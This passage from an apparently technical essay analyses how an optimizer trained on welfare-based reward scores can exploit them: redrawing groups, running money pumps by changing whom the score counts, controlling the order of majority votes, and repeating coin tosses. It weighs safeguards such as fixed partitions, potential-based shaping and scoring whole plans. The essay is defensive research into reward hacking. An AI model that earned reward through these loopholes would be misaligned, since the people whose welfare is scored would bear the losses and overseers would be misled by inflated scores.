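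When developers use the gap between two answers as a reward, a change in the strength of a preference can matter even if the preference doesn't reverse. In the earlier example with the KL penalty set at 0.2, an irrelevant third option that cut the lead from 2 to 1 would cut the better answer's advantage from a factor of about 22,000 to about 150. The experiment concerned financial risk, and the models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word) without reasoning first. It therefore doesn't show how often judges of welfare would make such errors. Measuring how a judge's answers change with phrasing is a separate task.

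### What the safeguards lose

Scoring individuals directly removes the incentive to redraw groups. If the reward is the lowest individual welfare, the opening example's four people receive a score of 1 under every grouping, and the score falls to 0 when the worst-off person's welfare does. Scores that add a term for each person, or rank everyone by welfare, are also unaffected by group labels. But the developer needs individual data, which hospitals or employers may not be able to share.

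The larger problem arises when group membership matters morally. Suppose two ethnic groups have two members each. In one society their welfare levels are (2, 2) and (8, 8), and in another they are (2, 8) and (2, 8). An individual score that ignores membership is the same for both societies. Someone who thinks that a gap between ethnic groups is evidence of discrimination, or is unjust in itself, would want the scores to differ. In the Association for Psychological Science's release, Chapman similarly suggests that grouping job candidates by gender might lead managers to hire or promote more women.

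A developer could give extra weight to members of a disadvantaged group while still adding up individual terms. But fixed weights can't respond to how the groups compare, so they would keep favouring that group after the gap had closed.

A developer can keep the comparison between groups by fixing the partition before the optimizer acts. The developer chooses the groups, assigns each person to one, and ignores any groups in the optimizer's own report. In the opening example, harming the worst-off person then lowers the score from 3 to 2.5. The disadvantages are that the score misses groups nobody listed and that the assignments become outdated. If the developer compares disabled and non-disabled people and someone becomes disabled after the start date, their losses count towards the wrong group. Developers could update the assignments on fixed dates, as with the list of who counts.

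Averaging the score over all partitions avoids the need to choose one. Four people can form two pairs in three ways. In the opening example, these give scores of 3, 3 and 5, an average of about 3.7. When the worst-off person falls to 0, the scores become 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5, and the average drops to about 3.2. A pure loss can't raise the average because it can't raise the score under any partition.

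With large groups, however, averaging removes most of the concern for the badly off. Suppose 50 people are at 0 and 50 are at 10. Random halves both tend to average near 5, so the expected score is about 4.6, whereas a partition that separated the two sets would score 0. There are also about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to divide 100 people into halves, so a developer would have to sample some of them, without letting the optimizer choose the sample.

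Averaging also gives a division by ethnicity no more weight than a random one, so it can't replace a fixed partition when group membership matters. Random groupings could still serve as a check. A developer might base the reward on a fixed partition, then compare the score under the optimizer's own grouping with scores under many random groupings of the same size. If the optimizer's grouping scored higher than almost all of them, the developer would have reason to examine how the optimizer chose it.

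## Earning reward by going round in a circle

Redrawing groups can raise a score only until the optimizer has found the most favourable grouping. The optimizer can earn much more from a series of rewarded changes that leads back to the starting point, because it can repeat the series. If somebody loses a little on every round, the series is a money pump. Philosophers and economists have discussed money pumps since the 1950s, mostly to argue that certain preferences are irrational.

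### From one person's preferences to a scoring rule

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955. Their Mr. S can become a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but assistant to full. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* quotes the passage in which a department head exploits this cycle. Mr. S pays $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move up to full professor. The department head then offers him the assistant professorship again for another payment.

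Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, develops the story into a general argument that preferences are irrational if they would lead an otherwise rational person, who knows the whole series of offers in advance, to pay for something they could have kept for free. The 1955 paper may have had a smaller aim. Gustafsson reads it as showing only that Mr. S would regret whichever post he chose, and Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that his choices would be irrational whether or not anyone took his money.

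Mr. S has the preferences, accepts the trades and loses the money. With a reward model, the scoring rule supplies the preferences, the optimizer makes the changes and collects the reward, and the people whose welfare changes bear the loss without having agreed to any of the trades. No one else has to gain what they lose, because the reward is only a number that training reinforces. Gustafsson treats the lost money as a sign that something is wrong with the preferences, but when an optimizer runs the pump on other people, their loss matters in itself.

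### Changing the counted set between steps

The running score (total welfare minus the gap between the best-off and the worst-off) is consistent when it covers everyone, but an optimizer can still earn reward by going round in a circle if the set of people counted changes between steps. Suppose a developer rewards the optimizer for each rise in the score and, to save effort, has the scoring program count only the people whose welfare the current step changes. The numbers are again invented.

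| Step | Counted set | Score before | Score after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9, 15) to (5, 5, 15) | First two people | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| (5, 5, 15) to (4, 9, 14) | All three people | 15 | 17 | 2 |

The first step leaves the third person at 15, so the program does not count that person. The second step takes a unit from the third person, so the program now counts all three people. The gap is 10 both before and after this step, while the total rises from 25 to 27.

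One round earns 4 points and takes 1 unit from the third person. Five rounds earn 20 points and leave the three people at (4, 9, 10). The third person has lost 5 units and nobody has gained, so this is an exploit by the pure-loss standard. The running score over all three people would not reveal this, because it is 17 at both the start and the end.

Under this program, the optimizer has to change the third person's welfare to keep earning reward. If that person stayed at 15 on the way back, the program would again count only the first two people, and the return would lose the 2 points that the first step earned. Raising the third person's welfare by a hundredth of a unit would work as well as lowering it. But if each move uses up some resource, the optimizer can take it from the third person without lowering its running score, since that score gives no weight to the exact welfare of the best-off.

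The reward depends on the number of rounds and hardly at all on the size of the loss. If the third person loses 1 unit per round, each of the first six rounds earns the full 4 points, for a total of 24. If they lose 0.01 units per round, 600 rounds earn 2,400 points for the same total loss of 6 units.

The annotator described earlier, who dropped bystanders from every comparison, would approve both steps, though counting only the people a step affects may look like a sensible way to leave out irrelevant information. A pump can also start when two offices score different steps and keep different lists of people. If the optimizer chooses whom to list, the third person's welfare doesn't have to change, and the pump can run indefinitely.

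### Scoring every step on everyone

Now suppose the program counts all three people at every step. Moving from (4, 9, 15) to (5, 5, 15) lowers the score from 17 to 15, and moving on to (4, 9, 14) raises it back to 17. The round earns −2 + 2 = 0. The same cancellation happens with any fixed score S and any series of distributions x₀, x₁, …, xₙ:

[S(x₁) − S(x₀)] + [S(x₂) − S(x₁)] + … + [S(xₙ) − S(xₙ₋₁)] = S(xₙ) − S(x₀)

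Each score in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the series ends where it began, those two are equal and the total is zero.

Five rounds would then leave the score unchanged, even though the third person ends up 5 units worse off. To penalize that loss, the score has to give everyone some weight. If the developer subtracted 0.9 times the gap instead of the whole gap, five rounds would lower the score over all three people from 18.1 to 17.6. The developer would still need to count the same people at every step, because if the program counted only the people affected by each step, the optimizer would earn 3.5 points per round.

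If a service adds new users to its list on fixed dates, the set of people it counts will still change. Suppose the list contains only the first two people. Moving them from (4, 9) to (5, 5) earns 2 points, and if the third person then joins at 15, moving the first two back earns another 2. The optimizer can earn reward in both directions only if the list changes between the moves, so yearly updates would limit it to one such opportunity a year. The developer could prevent even this by also rewarding the optimizer for the change in score when the list changes, which would make the total reward depend only on the start and the end. But the optimizer would then receive 5 points when the third person joined (5, 5), so it would again be rewarded for adding people.

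### Potential-based reward shaping

Researchers who train agents by trial and error often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, and they have met a similar problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that received an extra reward for progress as it learned to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly. If an agent gains reward for every metre it moves towards the goal but loses none for every metre it moves away, it gains reward on each lap, just as the scoring program above rewards both halves of a round.

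Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them. They attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the environment. Wiewiora (2003) gives the extra reward for moving from s to s′ as

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ = 1, this is the difference between two scores, and it cancels around a loop exactly as above.

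When γ is below 1, going round a loop earns the same extra reward as standing still for the same number of steps. For example, suppose Φ is the running score over all three people and γ is 0.9. Moving from 17 to 15 earns 0.9 × 15 − 17 = −3.5. Moving back earns 0.9 × 17 − 15 = 0.3, which is discounted to 0.27 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns −3.23. Staying at 17 for two steps earns −1.7 and then a discounted −1.53, which also adds up to −3.23.

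Ng and colleagues prove that adding a reward of this form never changes which policy is best. They also prove that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change except rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy look best. The scoring program's rewards don't have this form. If the optimizer lists the third person only on the way back, it earns +2 in each direction and ends where it started. Differences in potential around a loop must sum to zero, but these rewards sum to +4.

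However, the theorem concerns a reward added to another reward, whereas the welfare score here is the whole reward. If the optimizer received only the discounted difference F and the task never ended, its total reward would be −Φ(start) whatever it did (for any bounded potential), so it would have no incentive to help anyone. Undiscounted differences over a fixed period avoid this problem because they add up to the final score minus the initial one. The optimizer is then rewarded for leaving people with a higher score at the end, but not for how they fare in the meantime.

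### What a separable score blocks

A separable score blocks the pump differently. Moving the first two people from (4, 9) to (5, 5) changes the score by the same amount whether or not the program counts the third person. The move earns 0.6 under the earlier score, which counts each unit of welfare up to 5 in full and each unit above 5 at a tenth. Moving back loses 0.6, and taking a unit from the third person loses another 0.1. The optimizer therefore loses 0.1 each round, even though the program still counts only the people each step affects.

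The developer must still make sure that the program counts everyone whose welfare changes. Suppose the score is just total welfare and the optimizer can decide whom to list. It lowers the third person's welfare from 15 to 13 while they are off the list, then puts them back and raises it to 14. The program records the gain of 1 but not the loss of 2. After five such rounds, the optimizer has earned 5 points and the third person's welfare is down to 10.

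Developers therefore have to count everyone a decision affects whether or not the score is separable, but they have to fix the set of bystanders only if it is non-separable. This difference matters most when they can identify the people affected but can't agree on which bystanders to include.

### Cycles in people's own choices

Cycles can come from the people whose judgements a reward model learns, as well as from the scoring program. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) tested whether people choose between groups of patients by a shortcut called the similarity heuristic. Someone who uses it first checks whether one option is better in every respect. If neither is, and the options look similar in one respect but different in another, they ignore the similar respect and pick the option that is better in the other.

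The experiment had 82 participants, nearly three-quarters of them students, and the analysis covered 79. Participants decided which of two groups a health service should treat. Treatment would restore every patient in the chosen group to full health, which has a value of 1 on a scale where death is 0.

| Group | Health without treatment | Gain per patient | Patients | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
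| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

Each group in the table is worse off without treatment than the group above it and gains more in total. Utilitarians, who maximize total welfare, would therefore choose the lower of any two rows, and so would anyone who gives priority to the worse off. But neighbouring rows have similar gains per patient and quite different numbers of patients, so the similarity heuristic favours the upper row. One participant chose A over B because A helped 21 more people and the severity differed by only 0.04.

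Participants made each choice three times, and Voorhoeve and colleagues counted the option chosen at least twice as the person's preference. Majorities preferred A to B (58%), B to C (54%) and C to D (52%). When the groups were further apart, so that the gains also looked different, majorities preferred C to A (58%), D to A (68%) and D to B (76%). These majorities form three cycles: A over B over C over A, B over C over D over B, and A over B over C over D over A. (The paper's text reverses the majority between B and D shown in its results table. That would also produce three cycles, but the second would run through A, B and D.) A planner who followed the majority could replace C with B, B with A and A with C, and pay for three revisions to return to the original plan.

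Individual participants also had cyclical preferences. About 35% had cycles of the kind the heuristic predicts, and 5% had cycles of other kinds. Random errors would have produced predicted and other cycles equally often. The heuristic best described 42% of participants, or 37% when the analysis assumed that everyone found the same options similar. "Always help the worse off" best described another 35%.

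Arithmetic mistakes by participants trying to maximize total welfare probably don't explain the result, because when the alternatives looked different in both respects, most people helped the worse off even if this lowered the total. For example, 86% would rather treat 10 patients who each gained 0.95 than 50 who each gained 0.20, although the second group gained slightly more in total. The display may have contributed to the result, since it showed the number of patients in a larger font than the health values and never stated the gain per patient. Voorhoeve and colleagues acknowledge that perceptions of similarity depend on presentation.

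They conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on judgements from the heuristic. A developer has the same reason not to train a reward model to reproduce these cycles, because the choices fit neither a standard theory of justice nor the principles that the same people applied elsewhere. The experiment didn't vary any bystanders, so it doesn't cast the same doubt on every reversal that depends on who benefits.

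A reward model that gives each option a single number cannot represent the cycles. If each pair were compared equally often and preferences split as Voorhoeve and colleagues found, Bradley–Terry fitting would rank the groups E, D, C, A, B. This is the order of total gain, except that A ranks narrowly above B. A pairwise model could learn all three cycles, and an optimizer could then earn reward repeatedly by going round one. But majorities preferred E to every other group, so an optimizer that could choose E directly would have no cycle to follow.

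### Foresight, plans and refusals

The standard objections to the money-pump argument describe ways in which Mr. S could keep both his preferences and his money. One way is foresight, which defeats the simplest pump. Suppose Mr. S already has the full professorship and knows that the department head will offer him the assistant post, then the associate post, and then the full professorship again for a fee. He sees that taking the associate post would lead him to pay for the post he began with, so he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and remains an assistant professor without paying anything.

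Gustafsson replies with a pump in which the payment comes first. The department head offers to let Mr. S keep the full professorship for good if he pays $20. If he refuses, he can have the associate post, and if he refuses that too, he can have the assistant post. Mr. S knows that he would accept the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, so he pays. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept the full professorship without paying.

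A planning program that looks ahead can have the same problem if it compares outcomes by counting only the people who fare differently in them. For example, it could start again from (4, 9, 15) and receive offers of (4, 9, 14.5), then (4, 9, 14) and finally (5, 5, 15), with no further offers once it accepts one.

- At the last offer it would accept (5, 5, 15), because the first two people's score rises from 8 to 10.
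- At the second offer it would therefore compare (4, 9, 14) with (5, 5, 15). All three people differ, and (4, 9, 14) wins by 17 to 15.
- At the first offer it compares (4, 9, 14.5) with (4, 9, 14). Only the third person differs, so it accepts 14.5.

The third person has lost half a unit and nobody has gained. If the program counted all three people in every comparison, it would refuse (5, 5, 15) at the last offer and have no reason to accept the others.

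A reward model that scores one step at a time doesn't take later steps into account. The optimizer may plan ahead, and even if it doesn't, training reinforces whichever series of steps earned the most reward. The developer can compensate by scoring only completed plans, counting everyone when comparing the final outcome with the starting point. This works when the optimizer submits a whole plan, but less well when a system runs for months and nobody knows which step will be the last.

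Another objection, which Levy attributes to McClennen, is that Mr. S could resolve in advance to avoid any trades that would leave him exploited. Gustafsson argues that this approach runs into problems when spelled out. In his own argument, he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point, not on any earlier plan. Piper defends McClennen's proposal and argues that someone who could neither remember the past nor plan accordingly could not choose rationally.

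Resolve carries over well to an automated score, because a program can follow a fixed rule without checking at each step whether doing so is rational. The developer chooses the set of people to count at the start, and the program uses that set even when a smaller one would favour the current proposal. But this protects people only if the optimizer can't edit the set or the program.

Levy credits Schick with the reply that Mr. S might notice what was happening and refuse to trade any further. An automated score can do this only if the developer gives it a record of earlier outcomes and a rule for using them. A rule against exact repeats would fail in the central example, because the third person's welfare is different after every round. A better rule would reject any outcome that left somebody worse off than at some earlier point and nobody better off. This would stop the move to (4, 9, 14),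 but the optimizer could get round it by moving to (4.01, 9, 14). Refusal is therefore more useful as an alarm than as a complete safeguard.

If the optimizer can reach a money pump, the developer should expect training to find it eventually, because training is a search for whatever earns the most reward. Another objection, that money pumps are too rare to worry about, therefore doesn't apply to reward models. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who made this objection about Dutch books, which are series of bets that guarantee a loss. Lewis observed that few people offer such bets, and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse it. He thought the real fault was holding contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

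Leaving a person off a list changes nothing in anyone's life, so a developer can't justify removing the cycle by calling (5, 5) with the third person counted and (5, 5) without them two different outcomes. Levy discusses a similar redescription in John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. If staying at home means something different in each case, his preferences aren't cyclical. Broome warns that if people could always redescribe their options in this way, the ban on cycles would rule out nothing.

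### Whether competition protects people

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows that competitive markets can protect people whom a monopolist could exploit. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example in which a consumer has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days. Each day she cares half as much about every later day as about the present one, and she doesn't foresee that she will do the same tomorrow.

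A single trader first offers to exchange her supplies for 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46, which she finds just as good. On the second day she again counts the present double, so she agrees to swap the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less on every day than she started with. When traders compete, they have to offer better terms, and she ends up with 3, 2 and 1.

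Competition doesn't prevent every bad result. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer with the same daily preferences starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 and trades in a competitive market until she has 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, but by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off not trading.

The protection also has conditions. According to Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, the proof requires that consumers know current and future prices, that those prices stay fixed, and that preferences are separable over time, meaning they can be written as a sum with one term for each period. Laibson and Yariv themselves constructed a consumer whose preferences lack this property and who loses out even in a competitive market. Separability over time isn't the same as separability across people, so their theorem doesn't settle whether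 a score like total minus gap would be protected.

Competition also doesn't protect the people whose welfare a reward model scores as it protects the consumer. She can take her business to another trader, but they usually can't switch to another optimizer, and adding a second optimizer doesn't lower any price. If a developer ran several optimizers and kept the one with the highest reward, competition would make the problem worse. The developer would keep an optimizer that went round five times and earned 20 over one that left everyone at (4, 9, 15) and earned 0.

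## Controlling the order of decisions

A money pump brings people back to an earlier outcome, or close to it, so a developer can watch for repeats. But an optimizer that controls the agenda may not need to repeat an option. It can use a few majority votes to lead a group of graders (the people or models whose preferences decide each choice) to a result that they all rank below the starting point.

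### Three graders and four options

Suppose three graders rank four options as follows, with the best first.

| Grader | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, b, a |
| 2 | a, x, y, b |
| 3 | b, a, x, y |

The process starts at x, and a new option replaces the current one whenever at least two of the three graders prefer it. The optimizer first proposes a, which graders 2 and 3 prefer to x. It then proposes b, which graders 1 and 3 prefer to a. Finally it proposes y, which graders 1 and 2 prefer to b. The process ends at y, although all three graders rank y below x.

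If the graders are also the people affected, everyone has lost, so this is an exploit by the pure-loss standard. A rule against returning to earlier outcomes would not have stopped it.

The four options can come up in 12 different orders, since swapping the first two makes no difference. Five of these orders end at a, three at b, three at x and one at y, which is the worst result. A random order would therefore rarely end at y, but an optimizer that can choose the order only has to find the one order that ends there.

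It also needs at least three votes. With three graders, any two majorities share a member, who must prefer the result of two successive votes to the starting point, but three majorities may have no member in common.

### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that, under quite general conditions, majority choice behaves as it does with the rankings above. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out the theorem and its assumptions. The options are points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as spending on clinics and spending on schools. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If every option loses to some other option by majority vote, a finite series of proposals, each beating the one before it,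 leads from any point to any other.

A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, an option is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it, which almost never happens in two or more dimensions.

To use the theorem, an agenda setter must also know everyone's preferences and be free to propose any options in any order. The voters must vote sincerely, which means choosing the option they prefer in each pair without looking ahead.

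In an invented example, three graders have ideal budgets of (5, 10), (15, 10) and (10, 18), where the first number is spending on clinics and the second is spending on schools.

| Budget | Distance from grader 1's ideal | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Who prefers it to the previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 13) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | |
| (6, 15.5) | 5.6 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 1 and 3 |
| (14, 20) | 13.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2 and 3 |
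| (14, 0.5) | 13.1 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 1 and 2 |

After three votes, the budget is much further from every grader's ideal than it was at the start.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, dropped the assumption that voters judge by distance and assumed only that their preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Agendas can then reach almost any point, including points that every voter thinks worse than some alternative. Distributions of welfare among several people also form a multidimensional space, so the theorem can apply to graders who vote on them.

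Feld and colleagues argue that practical control is more limited. They use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, to measure how far voters are from having an unbeaten option. When the yolk is small, moving towards the centre of opinion is easy, but moving far away from it takes either a very long agenda or proposals that swing back and forth across the space. A program that can generate thousands of proposals can manage a long agenda more easily than a committee chair can. Limiting how much each proposal may change is a better safeguard. In the budget example, it could have blocked the last step, which cuts school spending from 20 to 0.5.

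Voting procedure can also limit the setter. Legislatures in Britain and the United States normally put the status quo into the final vote, so any other option has to beat it to win. In the example with four options, only a beats x, so with x in the final vote the process would have to end at a or x.

Publishing the whole agenda in advance helps if voters can look ahead. In the same example, graders who knew the agenda would see that choosing b over a leads to y. Graders 2 and 3 prefer a to y, so they would keep a. Annotators who see one pair at a time can't look ahead, and neither can a model that has learned only from their answers.

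*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) concludes that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, though Plott and Levine could not yet say how wide that range is. They had a practical reason to study this, because they belonged to a flying club that was to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting, and they had an opportunity to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly.

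Their early experiments severely restricted communication among committee members. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) reports a follow-up where discussion was easier and the agenda was still a predominant factor. Annotators who label comparisons separately usually don't discuss them, so they are closer to the early committees.

### When a learned reward resembles a majority

A pairwise preference model can reproduce the majority votes. If it learned the three graders' pooled choices exactly, it would predict a 67% chance that a beats x, that b beats a, and that y beats b. A program that kept whichever option the model put above 50% would follow the optimizer's agenda to y. Three reward models that vote would do the same if their rankings matched the graders', even though each ranking is consistent.

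A single scalar reward fitted by Bradley–Terry instead ranks the options by their Borda scores, provided the graders compare all pairs equally often. The scores are 67% for x, 56% for a, 44% for b and 33% for y, so every order of decisions ends at x. The equilibrium policy that Munos and colleagues proposed for pairwise models also avoids y, choosing x, a and b a third of the time each.

The order of proposals can still affect the result under a fixed scalar reward, as in the earlier example that began at (5, 5, 3), but it can't push the score below its starting level. This is no longer guaranteed if the reward function changes over time.

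### One treatment and two patients

A hospital has one treatment, worth 10 units of welfare to whichever of two patients receives it, and both patients are at 0. Giving it to the first patient leads to (10, 0), which has a running score of 10 − 10 = 0. A fair coin toss gives each patient an expected welfare of 5, and the score of (5, 5) is 10. A program that applies the running score to expected welfare therefore ranks the toss higher. Once the coin has landed, one patient has an expected welfare of 10 and the other has 0, so the score falls back to 0. A second toss would raise it to 10 again.

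Now suppose the program adds points for every rise in the score that follows a decision but subtracts none when chance lowers the score. If each repeated toss takes a day and the treatment loses 1 unit of value a day, nine repeats earn 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 points. By then the treatment is worth only 1 unit, so each patient has an even chance of 1 instead of an even chance of 10, and both are worse off. Subtracting points for the fall when the coin lands would remove the reward for repeating the toss.

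The program could instead score each possible outcome and average the scores. Both (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 0, so the toss also scores 0. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) write the two approaches as W(EU_A, EU_B), the value of the expected utilities, and E[W(U_A, U_B)], the expected value of the outcomes. The second approach gives no reason to hold a toss or to repeat one.

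According to Bommier and Zuber's *The Pareto principle of optimal inequality* (2009), Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who follows expected utility theory and respects unanimous preferences must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond (1967) objected that such a sum leaves no room for redistributing utility. In the hospital example, an equally weighted sum is 10 whether the hospital gives the treatment to the first patient or tosses a coin.

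Expected utility theory does make choices consistent over time. Bommier and Zuber cite Myerson (1981) among those who argue that consistency requires linearity in mixture, which means that two equally good prospects stay equally good when each is combined with the same third prospect in the same proportions. The preference for a toss violates this condition. Treating the first patient and treating the second both score 0. If each option is combined with an equal chance of treating the second patient, treating the first becomes a fair toss, which scores 10, while treating the second still scores 0. The condition resembles separability, but it concerns events that might have happened rather than bystanders.

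Machina (1989) suggested a way to value the coin flip without repeating it. In his example, which Andreoni and colleagues retell, a mother has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She flips a coin and Abby wins. Ben points out that his mother prefers a coin flip to giving the treat to either child, so she should flip again. She refuses because he has had his chance. Taking the first flip into account keeps her preference consistent over time, but it means she can no longer judge the choice only by what can still happen.

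People don't always take past risks into account in this way. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, offered participants either £8 for certain or an 80% chance of £14. Some faced the choice immediately, while others first had to get through a lottery that gave them a 25% chance of reaching it, run as either a single draw or six successive draws. Cubitt and colleagues found no evidence that this history affected the choice. But the participants were choosing for themselves, and may treat a chance they owe someone else differently.

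Refusing to value the toss can also mean ruling out a gamble that everyone affected wants to take. Suppose two people would each prefer an even chance of 10 or 0 to a certain 4. If one coin decides for both, they end up at (10, 10) or (0, 0), and the average running score is 10. If each has a separate coin, half of the possible outcomes leave one person at 10 and the other at 0, and the average falls to 5. The certain outcome, (4, 4), scores 8. The shared coin therefore ranks above the certain outcome and the separate coins rank below it, although each person faces the same gamble in both cases.

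Bommier and Zuber prove a general version of this conflict. With some exceptions, two planners who respect unanimous preferences, ignore what might have happened, and stick to their plans can't differ in how strongly they oppose inequality.

### Switching after the draw

Andreoni and colleagues tested how people handle the same tension. Their 702 participants divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, one of which would receive a $10 donation. A computer allocated 10 of the 20 tickets, and the participant allocated the rest.

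If the first family already holds ten red tickets, giving all ten blue tickets to the second makes their chances equal. Most participants made choices like this. When they then learned that the winning ticket was one of their own, many split their tickets equally between the families. Someone who splits the blue tickets equally on learning that the winning ticket is blue gives the first family a 75% chance overall, because it wins whenever the winning ticket is red and half the time when it is blue.

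Participants who had made only advance decisions before an unexpected chance to revise changed 68.3% of their allocations, and 71.1% of these changes were to an equal split. Across the four main groups, participants equalized the overall chances and then split the remaining tickets equally in 44.3% of pairs of choices. In another 17.2%, they equalized the overall chances and then kept that allocation, as Machina's mother would. Prior experience with both kinds of decision did not remove the pattern. Most participants were not simply indifferent, since they turned down an extra 10 cents for the prize in 56% to 75% of decisions to keep their chosen allocation.

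Participants may have wanted equal overall chances and then failed to stick to that aim, or they may have followed one rule throughout, equalizing whatever chances remained open. People who fail to stick to an aim should want to prevent later changes if they foresee them, whereas people who follow the rule should want to keep the option of making them.

Andreoni and colleagues therefore let 72 participants choose whether to give up the option to revise. They chose to give it up in 40.6% of decisions and to keep it in 30.2%, and were indifferent in the rest. These totals support the failure explanation less than they first appear to, because the choice varied with participants' earlier revisions. Those who had twice switched to an equal split kept the option more than half of the time and gave it up only 17% of the time. Those who had never revised gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps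 to avoid entering the same answer twice. When participants chose to keep the option, they revised 85.4% of their allocations.

In a separate test, 46 participants planned their revisions before they knew whether one of their tickets had won. If they wanted equal overall chances, they should have planned no change, but 57% of the plans were for an equal split. This was close to the 53% of final allocations that were equal splits when people revised after the draw. Many participants also said they had used the same reasoning both times.

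For these reasons, Andreoni and colleagues resist calling the switch inconsistent. It is inconsistent for someone who cares only about each family's overall chance, but not for someone who thinks each decision should treat the families equally when it is made. They accept that some participants wanted to restrain themselves, and they don't establish whether the others would keep the rule after thinking through its consequences. The planning test supports their view more directly than the commitment test, but it had few participants.

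Even a sincerely held, stable rule can let an optimizer control the outcome. To favor the first family, the optimizer can wait until the draw shows a blue ticket and then ask how to divide the blue tickets. An equal split gives that family a 75% chance overall. To favor the second family, it can ask before the draw and allow no revision, which holds the first family's chance to 50%. A reward model trained on both kinds of answer could approve either result. Michaelson's two-round version of the scholarship question changed people's choices without changing the final prizes, which suggests that timing can also matter outside single-prize lotteries.

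### Remembering what people have received

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The standard method assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. Rewarding the agent based on people's accumulated welfare can break this assumption, because the best action may depend on what each person has already received.

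Suppose a clinic can treat one of two patients each day for two days, and each treatment gives 10 units of welfare. The running score of their two-day totals is 20 if each patient gets one treatment and 0 if the same patient gets both. If the clinic's record shows only that two patients are waiting, a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state will treat the same patient twice. A policy that chooses at random will average 10. To score 20 every time, the agent has to remember who received the first treatment. If the score were total welfare, every policy would score 20 and the agent wouldn't need memory.

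A separable score can also require memory. If the developer adds up the square roots of the patients' two-day totals, treating each patient once scores about 6.3 and treating one patient twice scores about 4.5. But the agent then needs only the totals of the people its decision affects, whereas a non-separable score may also require the bystanders' totals. In the running example, the agent can't choose between (5, 5) and (4, 9) without knowing whether a third person has accumulated 15.

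Developers can add these totals to the state, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of people. Three people with whole-number totals from 0 to 100 have about a million possible combinations, and ten people have about 10²⁰. An agent can learn to treat similar combinations alike, but it may then miss small differences that reverse a ranking. If fairness depends on people's chances, the state also has to include past lotteries. If it records only that Abby is due to receive the treat, the agent can't tell whether she won it in a fair toss.

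### Scoring whole plans

The most direct safeguard against someone controlling the agenda is to score each complete plan from the original starting point, including what will happen after each chance event. In the example with four options, the graders would compare y with x and all reject y. In the hospital example, tossing once and treating the winner scores 10, while a plan to repeat the toss once scores 9 because of the day's delay.

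The plans must not compete in a series of majority votes, because an optimizer could then choose the order in which they are compared. A developer can give every plan a scalar score, or require the winning plan to beat the status quo in a final vote.

This safeguard also overrules some considered judgements. Suppose the $10 donation is worth 10 units of welfare to either Kenyan family. The plan to give all the blue tickets to the second family, then split those tickets equally if blue wins, gives the families expected welfare of 7.5 and 2.5. Its running score is 5, while a plan that never revises the first allocation scores 10. Yet most of the plans in Andreoni and colleagues' planning test called for an equal split.

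Finding the best plan can take a great deal of computation. With ten decisions, four options at each and a coin toss between one decision and the next, a decision could arise at 1,023 points, and there are about 10⁶¹⁶ plans. Planning programs usually avoid listing them all by solving the last decisions first and working backwards. Bommier and Zuber note that this method depends on ignoring what might have happened and on sticking to plans. The method works for a score averaged over final outcomes, as long as the program keeps the necessary totals. It can fail for a score of expected welfare, because whether the hospital should treat the first patient after heads depends on whom it would treat after tails.

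Judging whole plans also makes oversight harder. Annotators need more time to compare two ten-step plans than two single steps, so a developer gets fewer comparisons for the same money. A single score for the whole plan slows training because it doesn't show which step was at fault. Annotators may also overlook a harmful step that the plan calls for only after an unlikely event.

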